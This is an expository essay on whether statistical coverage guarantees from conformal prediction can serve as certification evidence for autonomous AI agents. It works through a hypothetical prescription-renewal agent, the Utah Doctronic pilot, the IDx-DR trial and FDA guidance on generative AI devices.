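# Statistical coverage guarantees as certification evidence for autonomous agents

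## What a certificate must show and what a coverage guarantee says

A coverage guarantee is a proven statement that a system's set of candidate answers contains a correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. It relies on a finite number of test cases and requires no knowledge of the system's internal workings, which makes it attractive for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outsiders cannot easily inspect. In certification, a regulator or an assessor it appoints decides whether a product meets stated requirements and may go into use. Certification evidence is the material a manufacturer submits for that decision, such as a clinical study of a new blood test.

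Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, proposed statistical guarantees as regulatory tools for machines that move among pedestrians. The same idea could apply to an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over several steps without a person approving each action. One example is software that reads a patient's record, asks a few questions and sends a prescription to the pharmacy. Medical device regulation is the most useful model for judging such guarantees as evidence, because device regulators already work with error rates and the uncertainty around them.

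### A hypothetical agent that renews prescriptions

A hypothetical agent handles requests to renew prescriptions by approving them, refusing them or referring them to a clinician. Some requests are unsafe to approve, for instance when a patient on a blood thinner has started a second drug that interacts with it. Refusing and referring both stop such a request.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a device separates two kinds of case. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the device flags, which for this agent means the share of unsafe requests it stops. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the device passes: here, the share of safe requests the agent lets through. Suppose the manufacturer tests it on 1,000 requests:

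| | Approved | Refused or referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Safe requests | 680 | 120 | 800 |

The sensitivity is 190 out of 200, or 95%, and the specificity is 680 out of 800, or 85%. Neither figure means much alone, because a useless agent that refers every request to a clinician has a sensitivity of 100%, though its specificity is zero.

Another 200 unsafe requests would probably have given a slightly different sensitivity. Regulators therefore look at a confidence bound, which is a limit computed from test data by a procedure that is wrong no more often than a stated rate, such as 5% of the time. For 190 requests stopped out of 200, the standard exact calculation gives a lower bound of 91.7% at 95% confidence. That is enough for a regulator who wants to be confident that sensitivity is at least 90%, but not for one who wants at least 93%, even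 though the measured sensitivity is 95%.

The example has a real counterpart in Utah, where Doctronic is running a pilot of AI prescription renewals. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, is therefore somewhat premature in describing the system as an autonomous AI agent able to renew 192 drugs. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians would check each renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients and after it goes out for the next 1,000. They would then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

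Nobody has certified the Utah system. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it did not plan to intervene. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement or approval.

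The pilot's early results include several performance figures that are easy to confuse. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 97% of them, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. When the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

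Sensitivity can be roughly calculated from these percentages, although none of them measures it directly. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 and stop 280, and about 193 of those stops would be correct (if the 69% applies to all of them). If a recommendation counts as unsafe whenever the first physician wanted more information, 65 recommendations are unsafe and the sensitivity is 193 out of 258, or 75%. If a recommendation counts as safe whenever either physician was satisfied, only 22 are unsafe and the sensitivity is 90%. The AI and the requests are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the reference standard, the method used to decide the right answer for each case.

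### How a medical device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most moderate-risk (class II) devices go through a premarket notification called a 510(k). According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, regulatory controls must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and its probable benefits must outweigh its probable risks. A device that succeeds can serve as a predicate for later ones. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness rather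 than the comparison used in a 510(k), as FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains. In the European Union, devices above the lowest risk class generally need a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that usually audits the manufacturer's quality management system. Depending on the device, the notified body also reviews the technical documentation, according to EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*. The manufacturer can then affix the CE mark and sell the device.

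An agent that renews prescriptions by itself may well have no predicate device, which would leave De Novo classification or premarket approval as the routes to market. The FDA has begun to consider such products. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a discussion paper the agency published in August 2026 covers autonomous functions such as prescribing medication.

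US law leaves some room for unfamiliar kinds of evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a manufacturer may submit evidence in any form, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". To show effectiveness, the U.S. Code permits valid scientific evidence other than formal investigations if qualified experts can "fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that the device will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. A coverage guarantee might qualify, but experts would have to judge whether it does, because the test sets no numerical threshold.

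### Why the question has arisen

Laws on AI increasingly require developers to demonstrate accuracy and robustness but seldom specify what figure would suffice. Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act require documentation of risk management, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, but Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation. Developers who must prove that a system is accurate enough, without knowing what level is required, have good reason to look for a method that at least yields a defensible number.

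### How a coverage guarantee works

The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses labelled test cases to set a threshold so that a coverage guarantee holds for any underlying model. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has one of four diseases: A, B, C or D. An ordinary model might predict B. A conformal predictor might instead produce the set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, so the doctor knows what to test for next. The set is correct if the patient has B or D, and wrong otherwise. Doctors can choose a higher confidence level, but the sets tend to get larger. At 100% the set contains all four diseases and is useless.

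For the renewal agent, the candidate answers are "safe" and "unsafe". The developer needs a calibration set, the labelled cases from which the threshold is computed. Say it consists of 999 past requests that clinicians have labelled and that the developer kept out of training. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The model gives each of the 999 requests a score for how well its correct label fits it.
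2. The developer sorts these scores and takes the 50th lowest as the threshold.
3. When a new request arrives, the model scores both possible labels, and the set includes each label that reaches the threshold.
4. The agent approves if the set contains only "safe" and refuses if it contains only "unsafe". If the set contains both labels or neither, the agent refers the request to a clinician.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that test cases and future cases could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. If the new request is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (leaving ties aside). The set misses the correct label exactly when that score is among the lowest 50, which has a probability of 5%, so coverage is 95%.

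Coverage stays at 95% even with a poor model, although more sets then contain both labels and the agent refers more requests. The guarantee does require the calibration cases to be exchangeable with ordinary traffic, and a developer can break this condition by accident. Unsafe requests are presumably uncommon, so a developer might collect extra ones until they make up 200 of every 1,000 calibration cases. If they make up only 50 of every 1,000 requests in ordinary traffic, the calibration cases and the traffic are not exchangeable.

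The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases and all possible calibration sets. Bellotti and Zhao interpret the set {B, D} to mean that the disease is B or D with 95% probability. That is a natural way to explain it to a doctor, but it is less precise than the theorem, which is about the long run of patients. For patients with John Smith's symptoms, the sets could contain the true disease much less often.

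### The argument in five premises

Someone who offers a coverage guarantee as certification evidence is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The theorem behind the guarantee is valid.
2. The theorem's assumptions hold for the agent.
3. The quantity the theorem bounds is the one the regulator cares about.
4. The bound is tight enough to meet the regulator's threshold.
5. The bound stays true while the agent is in use.

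The certificate needs all of them. The mathematics is the least doubtful part, since anyone competent can check the proof. But Bellotti and Zhao point out that the guarantee assumes the program has no coding errors, and they recommend testing the actual coverage anyway.

Exchangeability is much less certain for an agent. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many patients in Utah return almost immediately for a second renewal, and sometimes a third. Two requests from one patient will usually resemble each other more than two requests from strangers, so a developer cannot treat all requests as exchangeable. The developer may have to treat each patient as the unit instead, which leaves fewer cases for calibration.

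A valid guarantee can also bound the wrong error rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests in ordinary traffic are unsafe. Coverage of 95% allows 50 wrong sets in every 1,000, and all 50 could be on the unsafe requests. The agent would then approve every unsafe request, so its sensitivity would be zero even though the coverage guarantee still held. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on unsafe requests alone, but has to find enough of them.

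A bound is also loose when the test includes few unsafe requests. In the table above, an agent that stopped 190 of 200 unsafe requests had a lower bound of 91.7% on sensitivity. An agent that stops 19 of 20 has the same measured sensitivity, 95%, but its lower bound is only 78.4%. If one request in twenty is unsafe, clinicians must label about 400 ordinary requests to find 20 unsafe ones, and about 4,000 to find 200.

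Once the agent is in use, both the agent and its cases start to change. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often physicians found it overly cautious. The company also hopes to add drugs to the list once the system has proved safe. Tuning would produce a different agent, and adding drugs would cause distribution shift, a difference between the cases in testing and those in use. After either change, a threshold calibrated earlier would no longer guarantee anything about coverage.

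All of this assumes that the regulator has fixed a threshold. Levy and Perl argue that a public authority must set the acceptable failure probability before testing starts, and that neither the developer nor the system's own behavior can supply it. This seems right, because a developer who has already seen a lower bound of 91.7% can easily argue that 90% was always enough. Utah's agreement lists physician concordance among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark, so we cannot tell whether the 91% agreement reported so far is a pass.

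## How device regulators judge sensitivity and specificity

Device regulators already expect manufacturers to set the threshold before the test. A manufacturer first defines the device's purpose and patient population, then decides how to establish the correct answers and which performance goals the device must beat. The manufacturer then locks the device, tests it on new cases, and compares the confidence bounds with those goals. Most of this procedure comes from nonbinding FDA guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the legal requirements.

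### Intended use and population

In its 2013 guidance on pivotal studies (the main clinical studies behind an application), the FDA tells manufacturers to evaluate a diagnostic device in the context of its intended use. The intended use includes what the device detects, who operates it, when, and on which patients. The renewal agent's intended use might be to decide, without a clinician, whether adults may renew existing prescriptions for blood thinners. In that case, even a large study of its decisions about blood pressure drugs would be of little help.

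Sensitivity and specificity depend on the population as well as the device. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns of spectrum bias, which arises when a study leaves out important kinds of patient. Often the study includes very healthy and very sick people but omits the harder cases in between. A developer could make the same mistake by testing the agent only on obvious drug interactions and routine renewals. The simplest protection is to include every eligible request in the test, in the order it arrives.

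That is expensive when unsafe requests are rare, so developers may want to add extra ones to the sample. This enrichment doesn't change sensitivity if the extra requests resemble ordinary unsafe ones, but it changes how often the agent is right when it stops or allows a request. In the test of 1,000 requests described earlier, 200 were unsafe, and the agent stopped 310, of which 190 (61%) were unsafe. If only 50 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, the same agent stops about 48 unsafe requests and 143 safe ones, so only 25% of the requests it stops are unsafe.

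### The reference standard

The manufacturer also needs a reference standard, which the FDA describes as the best available method for determining whether the condition is present. The standard must not use the new device's output. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, preferably before the study collects any cases. Otherwise the FDA wants manufacturers to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. The physician agreement figures from Utah's pilot would probably fall under this rule unless a regulator accepted the physicians' judgment as the reference standard.

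The FDA also rejects discrepant resolution, in which a second expert reviews only the cases where the device and the first expert disagree. Suppose a second clinician reviews the 10 requests that the agent approved and the first clinician thought unsafe, and decides that 5 were safe. The agent's measured sensitivity rises from 190 out of 200 (95%) to 190 out of 195 (97.4%). But nobody has checked the 680 requests that the agent and the first clinician both considered safe, and any shared mistakes there would lower the figure.

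An agent built on conformal prediction sometimes refers a request to a clinician instead of answering yes or no. The FDA calls such results equivocal and warns that discarding them will probably bias the performance estimates. Suppose 100 of the 120 safe requests the agent stopped were referrals. Excluding them would raise its specificity from 85% to 97%, even though those 100 patients still had to wait for a clinician. The FDA suggests, as one option, reporting two sets of figures, counting equivocal results as positive in one and negative in the other.

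### Performance goals, a locked device and new cases

A performance goal is a numerical threshold, fixed before the study, that a device's measured performance must beat. The FDA prefers goals that a medical society or standards organization has developed or accepted. It does not generally recommend goals that a manufacturer invents or that the FDA sets unilaterally for a single application. Meeting a goal does not guarantee acceptance, since reviewers may still find mixed results or unusual signals in the data.

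*Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), by Chen, Lu and Simonetti of the FDA, recommends locking the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data. A lock prevents the developer from adjusting the algorithm until it happens to pass. For example, suppose an agent must show that its sensitivity exceeds 90% in a test on 200 unsafe requests. An agent with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% should fail, and it has only a 3.2% chance of passing. But a developer who tries 20 such agents has a 48% chance that at least one passes, if their errors are independent. Versions of one agent tested on the same requests would make many of the same errors, which lowers the 48% figure but does not remove the problem.

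The test cases must also be new to the device. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images for a clinician, so it does not apply directly to autonomous systems, but its advice on test data is still relevant. The agency discourages reusing test cases. It advises manufacturers who want to do so to draw the cases at random from a growing database, limit how often each one is used, log every access, and keep the cases away from the algorithm's developers. Chen and colleagues add that randomly splitting one database into training and test data is a weak check, because the two sets resemble each other more than either resembles data from a new clinic.

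The developer of a conformal agent must lock its threshold, along with the rest of the agent, before testing. Because the calibration set determines that threshold, it cannot also serve as the regulator's independent test set, and the developer must pay clinicians to label both sets.

### The exact binomial bound

Once the results are in, the manufacturer calculates a confidence bound. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after two statisticians. It treats each test case as an independent draw with the same unknown probability of failure, p. For sensitivity, a failure is an unsafe request that the agent approves. The probability of seeing x or fewer failures in n cases is then the sum, over every i from 0 to x, of

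C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i cases fail. The larger p is, the less likely such a small number of failures becomes. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%.

The agent in the running example approved 10 of 200 unsafe requests. Trying different values of p gives the following probabilities:

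| Assumed failure rate | Chance of 10 or fewer failures in 200 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 58% |
| 7% | 17% |
| 8.3% | 5.2% |
| 9% | 2.5% |

The probability reaches 5% at a failure rate of about 8.33%. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the 91.7% lower bound on sensitivity quoted earlier. The bound exceeds the true sensitivity only when the test produces unusually few failures, which by design happens at most 5% of the time. The same calculation for specificity, with 680 of 800 safe requests approved, gives a lower bound of 82.8%.

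"95% confidence" can refer to a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. The FDA recommends reporting two-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For the agent's sensitivity, the lower end of the two-sided interval is 91.0%, while the one-sided lower bound is 91.7%. That difference could decide whether the agent passes, so the study plan should specify which bound counts.

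Repeat patients are a problem here too, because the bound assumes independent cases. If the 200 unsafe requests came from only 60 patients, the true uncertainty would probably be larger. However, the bound applies to the specific locked agent that was tested, whereas a marginal coverage guarantee does not rule out that this agent had an unlucky calibration set.

### How many cases a study needs

The formula is simplest when the agent makes no mistakes. If its failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate, the developer needs enough cases to bring this probability down to 5% or less. That takes at least 299 cases for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the number of cases needed.

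If one in twenty ordinary requests is unsafe, clinicians would have to label about 6,000 requests to find 300 unsafe ones, and about 60,000 to find 3,000. Even a perfect score on the 200 unsafe requests in the running example would only show that sensitivity is at least 98.5%.

Few agents will be perfect, and each failure raises the number of cases needed. To show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the developer needs:

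| Failures observed | Unsafe requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 1,693 |

The developer has to choose the number of cases and the permitted number of failures in advance. Adding cases to the original 299 whenever the agent fails gives a bad agent several chances to pass, so the simple calculation no longer keeps the error rate at 5%.

That choice should leave a good agent with a good chance of passing, which statisticians call power. Chen and colleagues mention 80% as an example of a reasonable chance, and a company staking a product on one study might want 90%. The number of cases then depends on how good the agent really is:

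| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 299 cases and no failures allowed | Cases needed for at least a 90% chance | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 473 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 55% | 773 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 2,546 | 17 |

Testing an agent that fails half as often as the limit allows takes more than eight times the minimum number of cases. With fewer cases, the agent will often fail the test even though its true failure rate is within the limit.

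The running example is less demanding. For a goal of 90% sensitivity, a test on 200 unsafe requests allows up to 12 failures. An agent whose true sensitivity is 95% passes this test about 80% of the time, and just over 90% of the time if the test uses 239 requests and allows up to 16 failures. If the agent's true sensitivity is only 92%, the developer would need roughly 1,800 unsafe requests for the same chance of passing, which means collecting about 36,000 ordinary requests. Improving a marginal agent often takes less work than proving that it meets the goal.

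### The IDx-DR study

IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA authorized in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No clinician has to interpret the images. The study behind the authorization, as described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), closely followed the procedure above.

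The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider images and retinal scans of the same patients. Three expert readers then graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the manufacturer from accessing the system or the results until the study ended. The analysis counted each patient once, by the worse eye, so it did not treat two eyes from one person as independent cases.

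The researchers enriched the sample partway through by seeking patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. The final analysis included 198 patients with more than mild disease, 101 of whom came from this enrichment, and 621 without it. The researchers had planned for at least 149 and 682, respectively. The other 81 of the 900 enrolled patients were excluded: 8 did not complete the procedures, 40 lacked a completed reference grading, and the software could not produce a result for 33.

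The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and passed 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, including a correction to specificity for the enrichment, the results were:

| | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

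A null hypothesis is the claim a study is designed to reject. The null hypotheses here were that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The alternative hypothesis is the performance the researchers assume when they calculate how many patients they need. To succeed, the study had to reject both null hypotheses, each at a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. It did, because the lower confidence bounds for sensitivity and specificity were above these thresholds.

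Published descriptions emphasize the higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues' abstract presents them as superiority endpoints that the system exceeded. The FDA's decision record, DEN180001, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics in *IDx-DR*, calls them "performance thresholds". The lower bound for specificity, 88.3%, exceeds its threshold, but for sensitivity only the estimate does, since the lower bound is 81.8%. For the exact lower bound on the same two-sided interval to exceed 85%, the software would have had to flag 179 of the 198 patients instead of 173.

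The IDx-DR study showed with high confidence that sensitivity was above 75%, and in fact above 81%, but it did not show with the same confidence that sensitivity was above 85%. Developers who cite the study as a precedent therefore promise more than it showed if they promise a regulator a lower bound of 85%, and they offer weaker evidence if they report only an estimate above 85% without testing a null hypothesis.

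Software that rejects poor images may be rejecting the difficult cases, so Chen and colleagues recommend a worst-case analysis that counts rejected cases as errors. Among the 33 patients for whom IDx-DR gave no result, 10 had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed lowers the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. Counting all 33 as flagged is arguably fairer, since under the label they should be retested or referred to an eye specialist. Sensitivity is then 88.0%, and specificity drops from 89.5% to 86.3%. Evaluators face the same choice about the cases the renewal agent refers.

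Abràmoff and colleagues ran their own worst-case analysis, which assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 patients without a reference grading. They report a sensitivity of 80.7% (interval 76.7–84.2%), which still excludes 75%. That interval looks too narrow. If the number of correct detections stayed at 173, a sensitivity of 80.7% implies about 214 patients with the disease, and the exact lower bound for that many is roughly 75%. The worst-case result may therefore have cleared 75% by less than the reported interval suggests.

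An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a more demanding reference standard and less experienced photographers. A developer who tests an agent on tidy archived requests could see a similar drop in real use. In a separate repeatability study, 24 patients each went through the imaging process 10 times, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. An agent based on a language model may give different answers to the same request, so its developer would need a comparable test.

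The FDA classified IDx-DR as a moderate-risk device and set conditions for later devices of the same type. According to the record on Innolitics, manufacturers must report confidence intervals for each performance measure, test under anticipated conditions of use, and justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent. The conditions set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and the goals differ from study to study even for one disease and one type of device. A later retinopathy device had goals of more than 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity and reached 93% and 91% in a study of 531 people, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*.

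Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes an evaluation of a later version of the device on 850 participants from the original IDx-DR study. This saves the cost of a new study, but the FDA's imaging guidance recommends controls for this kind of reuse.

### Benefit, risk and uncertainty

The FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2011) explains that even when a device beats its performance goal, the agency must still weigh probable benefits against probable risks. The agency can therefore accept a sensitivity in one device that it would reject in another.

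The FDA judged that the benefits of IDx-DR outweighed its risks. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, so for many the realistic alternative to the software was no exam. The FDA reasoned that a missed case could usually be caught at a later screening, because the disease progresses slowly and patients should return. A false alarm would lead to an eye exam that the patient should have had anyway. The missed cases were also mostly milder ones. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients with vision-threatening disease visible in the reference photographs.

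The renewal agent has a weaker case on several of these points. When it wrongly approves a blood thinner alongside an interacting drug, the patient may start bleeding within days, long before anyone reviews the prescription again. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary requests are unsafe, an agent with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity approves about 808 safe requests and 2 or 3 unsafe ones. At the lower confidence bound on sensitivity, it approves about 4 unsafe ones. Whether the benefit justifies the risk depends on how badly those patients might be hurt and what would happen to the patients with safe requests without the agent. Some would get the same renewal from a clinician a day later, while others might run out of medicine. A coverage guarantee addresses only the error rate in this comparison.

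Under its 2019 guidance, the FDA may also accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks, for instance when patients lack good alternatives or when data collected after release can resolve open questions. A lower bound of 88% might therefore be enough for an agent in a region with almost no clinicians but too low for one in a well-staffed hospital. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes it harder for developers to know in advance what bound will suffice.

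### Better detection and better outcomes

Most diagnostic devices reach the market based on accuracy studies, which compare the device's output with a reference standard without using it to treat patients. Outcome studies track what happens to patients when clinicians act on the output. The same device can look quite different in the two kinds of study.

Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported mammography in The Lancet in January 2026. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These later cancers are closer to what matters to patients, because they include tumors that screening missed or that grew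 quickly afterwards.

If the two groups were the same size and the undetected cancers were those diagnosed between screenings, radiologists with AI found about 29% more cancers at screening and 12% fewer appeared later, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from the additional detections. Some of those additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI improves detection, but weaker evidence that it spares women a later diagnosis. Neither figure measures deaths from breast cancer.

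The gap between accuracy and outcomes is harder to ignore for an agent. The FDA considers outcome studies appropriate when diagnosis and treatment happen at the same time, or when the benefit of an accurate diagnosis is unclear. The renewal agent judges a request and sends the prescription in one step, so even an excellent bound on its sensitivity might not be enough. Its developer might also have to compare outcomes, for example hospital admissions for bleeding, between patients who used the agent and patients who went to a clinician.

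## What regulators now ask of generative and agentic systems

The procedure that led to IDx-DR's authorization suits a device with a fixed kind of input and a short list of possible outputs. Generative AI is harder to test this way because users can type almost anything and the same question can get different answers. In its August 18, 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA wrote that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, according to MedTech Dive.

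A developer can put a statistical bound on the failure rate even when the range of possible inputs is huge. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 cases without a failure, whether patients could send a thousand different requests or a billion. But the developer needs a random sample of what patients actually send, and the failure rate on any one rare kind of request could be much higher than the bound.

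### The status of the FDA's paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not convey what evidence the agency expects in future submissions. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from decisions on individual devices. Developers of agents may therefore learn more from the next few authorizations than from the discussion paper. Covington also expects the FDA to keep its existing standard of evidence for generative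 devices, so the "valid scientific evidence" test described earlier would still apply.

### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it provides information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. At the next level, its information directs action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care. Above that, the software acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts fully autonomously. The second axis is the potential consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

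Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Software for patients may rank higher than software for clinicians because patients often cannot check the output.

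The hypothetical renewal agent is fully autonomous, which puts it at the far end of the first axis. Its place on the second axis depends on the drug, because wrongly renewing a blood thinner is more likely to kill a patient than wrongly renewing a skin cream. A developer with a long list of drugs might need separate evidence for the most dangerous ones, since a single average error rate would combine them with the safer drugs.

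*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, independence is a rough substitute for probability, since fewer people can catch an autonomous device's errors. The grid has no place for the measured error rate that a coverage guarantee could contribute, so an agent that is wrong 1% of the time occupies the same square as one that is wrong 10% of the time. The guarantee could only help the developer meet whatever requirements come with that square. Covington notes that the FDA has not said what those requirements would be, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

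The FDA also plans to consider errors in both directions when software decides whether a patient needs more care, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Sending too few patients to a clinician delays treatment, and sending too many wastes resources and makes patients anxious. A coverage guarantee does not limit unnecessary referrals, so the developer would have to report them separately. If the renewal agent referred 100 of the 800 safe requests in its test, the upper bound on its rate of unnecessary referrals would be about 15%.

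### Ten benchmarking elements

The FDA's approach to testing before release borrows from medical training. Medical schools examine students on a set of competencies, rather than on every patient they might meet, and then supervise them in practice. For a device, the equivalent of the exam would be benchmarking, which is large-scale testing outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the FDA would select the ones relevant to each device. The right-hand column below shows what a coverage guarantee could add.

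| Element | What the FDA would examine | What a coverage guarantee could add |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing danger and escalating | Time to escalation, false reassurance, too much or too little escalation | A bound on missed emergencies, if the developer calibrates on emergencies alone |
| Staying within scope | Prompt injection (hidden instructions in the input), manipulation, drift in long conversations, excessive refusal | Very little, because attackers choose their inputs |
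| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | A rule for when to refer a case to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions | A bound on wrong answers for a defined set of questions |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | A bound only if clinicians can label a whole interview as adequate or not |
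| Calculation | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions | A range of doses that usually contains the right one |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language | A bound on unacceptable replies, if raters can agree on what is unacceptable |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs | A bound across cases, but repeated runs of one case do not count as new cases |
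| Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, literacy levels | A separate bound for each group with enough cases |
| Agentic competencies | Safe planning, recognizing tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions | A bound on failed episodes |

The third element is the closest match, because a conformal agent refers uncertain requests instead of guessing. But the guarantee is only as current as its labels. If clinicians labelled the calibration requests under last year's guideline, the agent may confidently repeat that guideline's mistakes while its measured coverage still looks fine.

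Another limit is that 95% coverage is too low for calculations such as converting pounds to kilograms, which have one right answer that ordinary software can get right every time. A set of plausible doses is useful when good clinicians could choose slightly different ones.

The last element concerns the episode, one complete run of an agent on one task from request to final action. A renewal episode might include reading the record, checking a drug database, questioning the patient and sending the prescription. If an episode has ten steps and each step has a 1% chance of error, up to 10% of episodes could contain an error. A guarantee for each step is therefore much weaker than the same guarantee for the whole episode. The agent may also approve a request with great confidence because a fault made the drug database return an empty list of interactions. The guarantee accounts for such faults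 only if they occurred about as often in the calibration episodes as they do in use.

According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges that agents may pose unique risks but does not propose a separate framework for them. Hall Render reports that the agency instead asks how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the acceptance criteria. The FDA also notes that some healthcare agents, such as those that only coordinate care or write documentation, may not be medical devices.

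### Conditions for a valid benchmark

Under the FDA's proposal, developers would fix the scope, scoring rules and acceptance criteria before testing. Both expert graders and AI graders would be independent of the device maker and of the company that built the underlying model. The test would cover the final device as patients or clinicians would use it. All of this suits a coverage guarantee, whose threshold is specific to one configuration of one agent.

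Public benchmarks are less suitable. Innolitics reports that the FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with them. A benchmark is contaminated when its test cases were in the model's training data. If a developer used contaminated cases for calibration, the model would give their correct labels unusually high scores, which would set the threshold too high. More of the correct labels would then fall below the threshold on new requests, and actual coverage would be below the guaranteed level.

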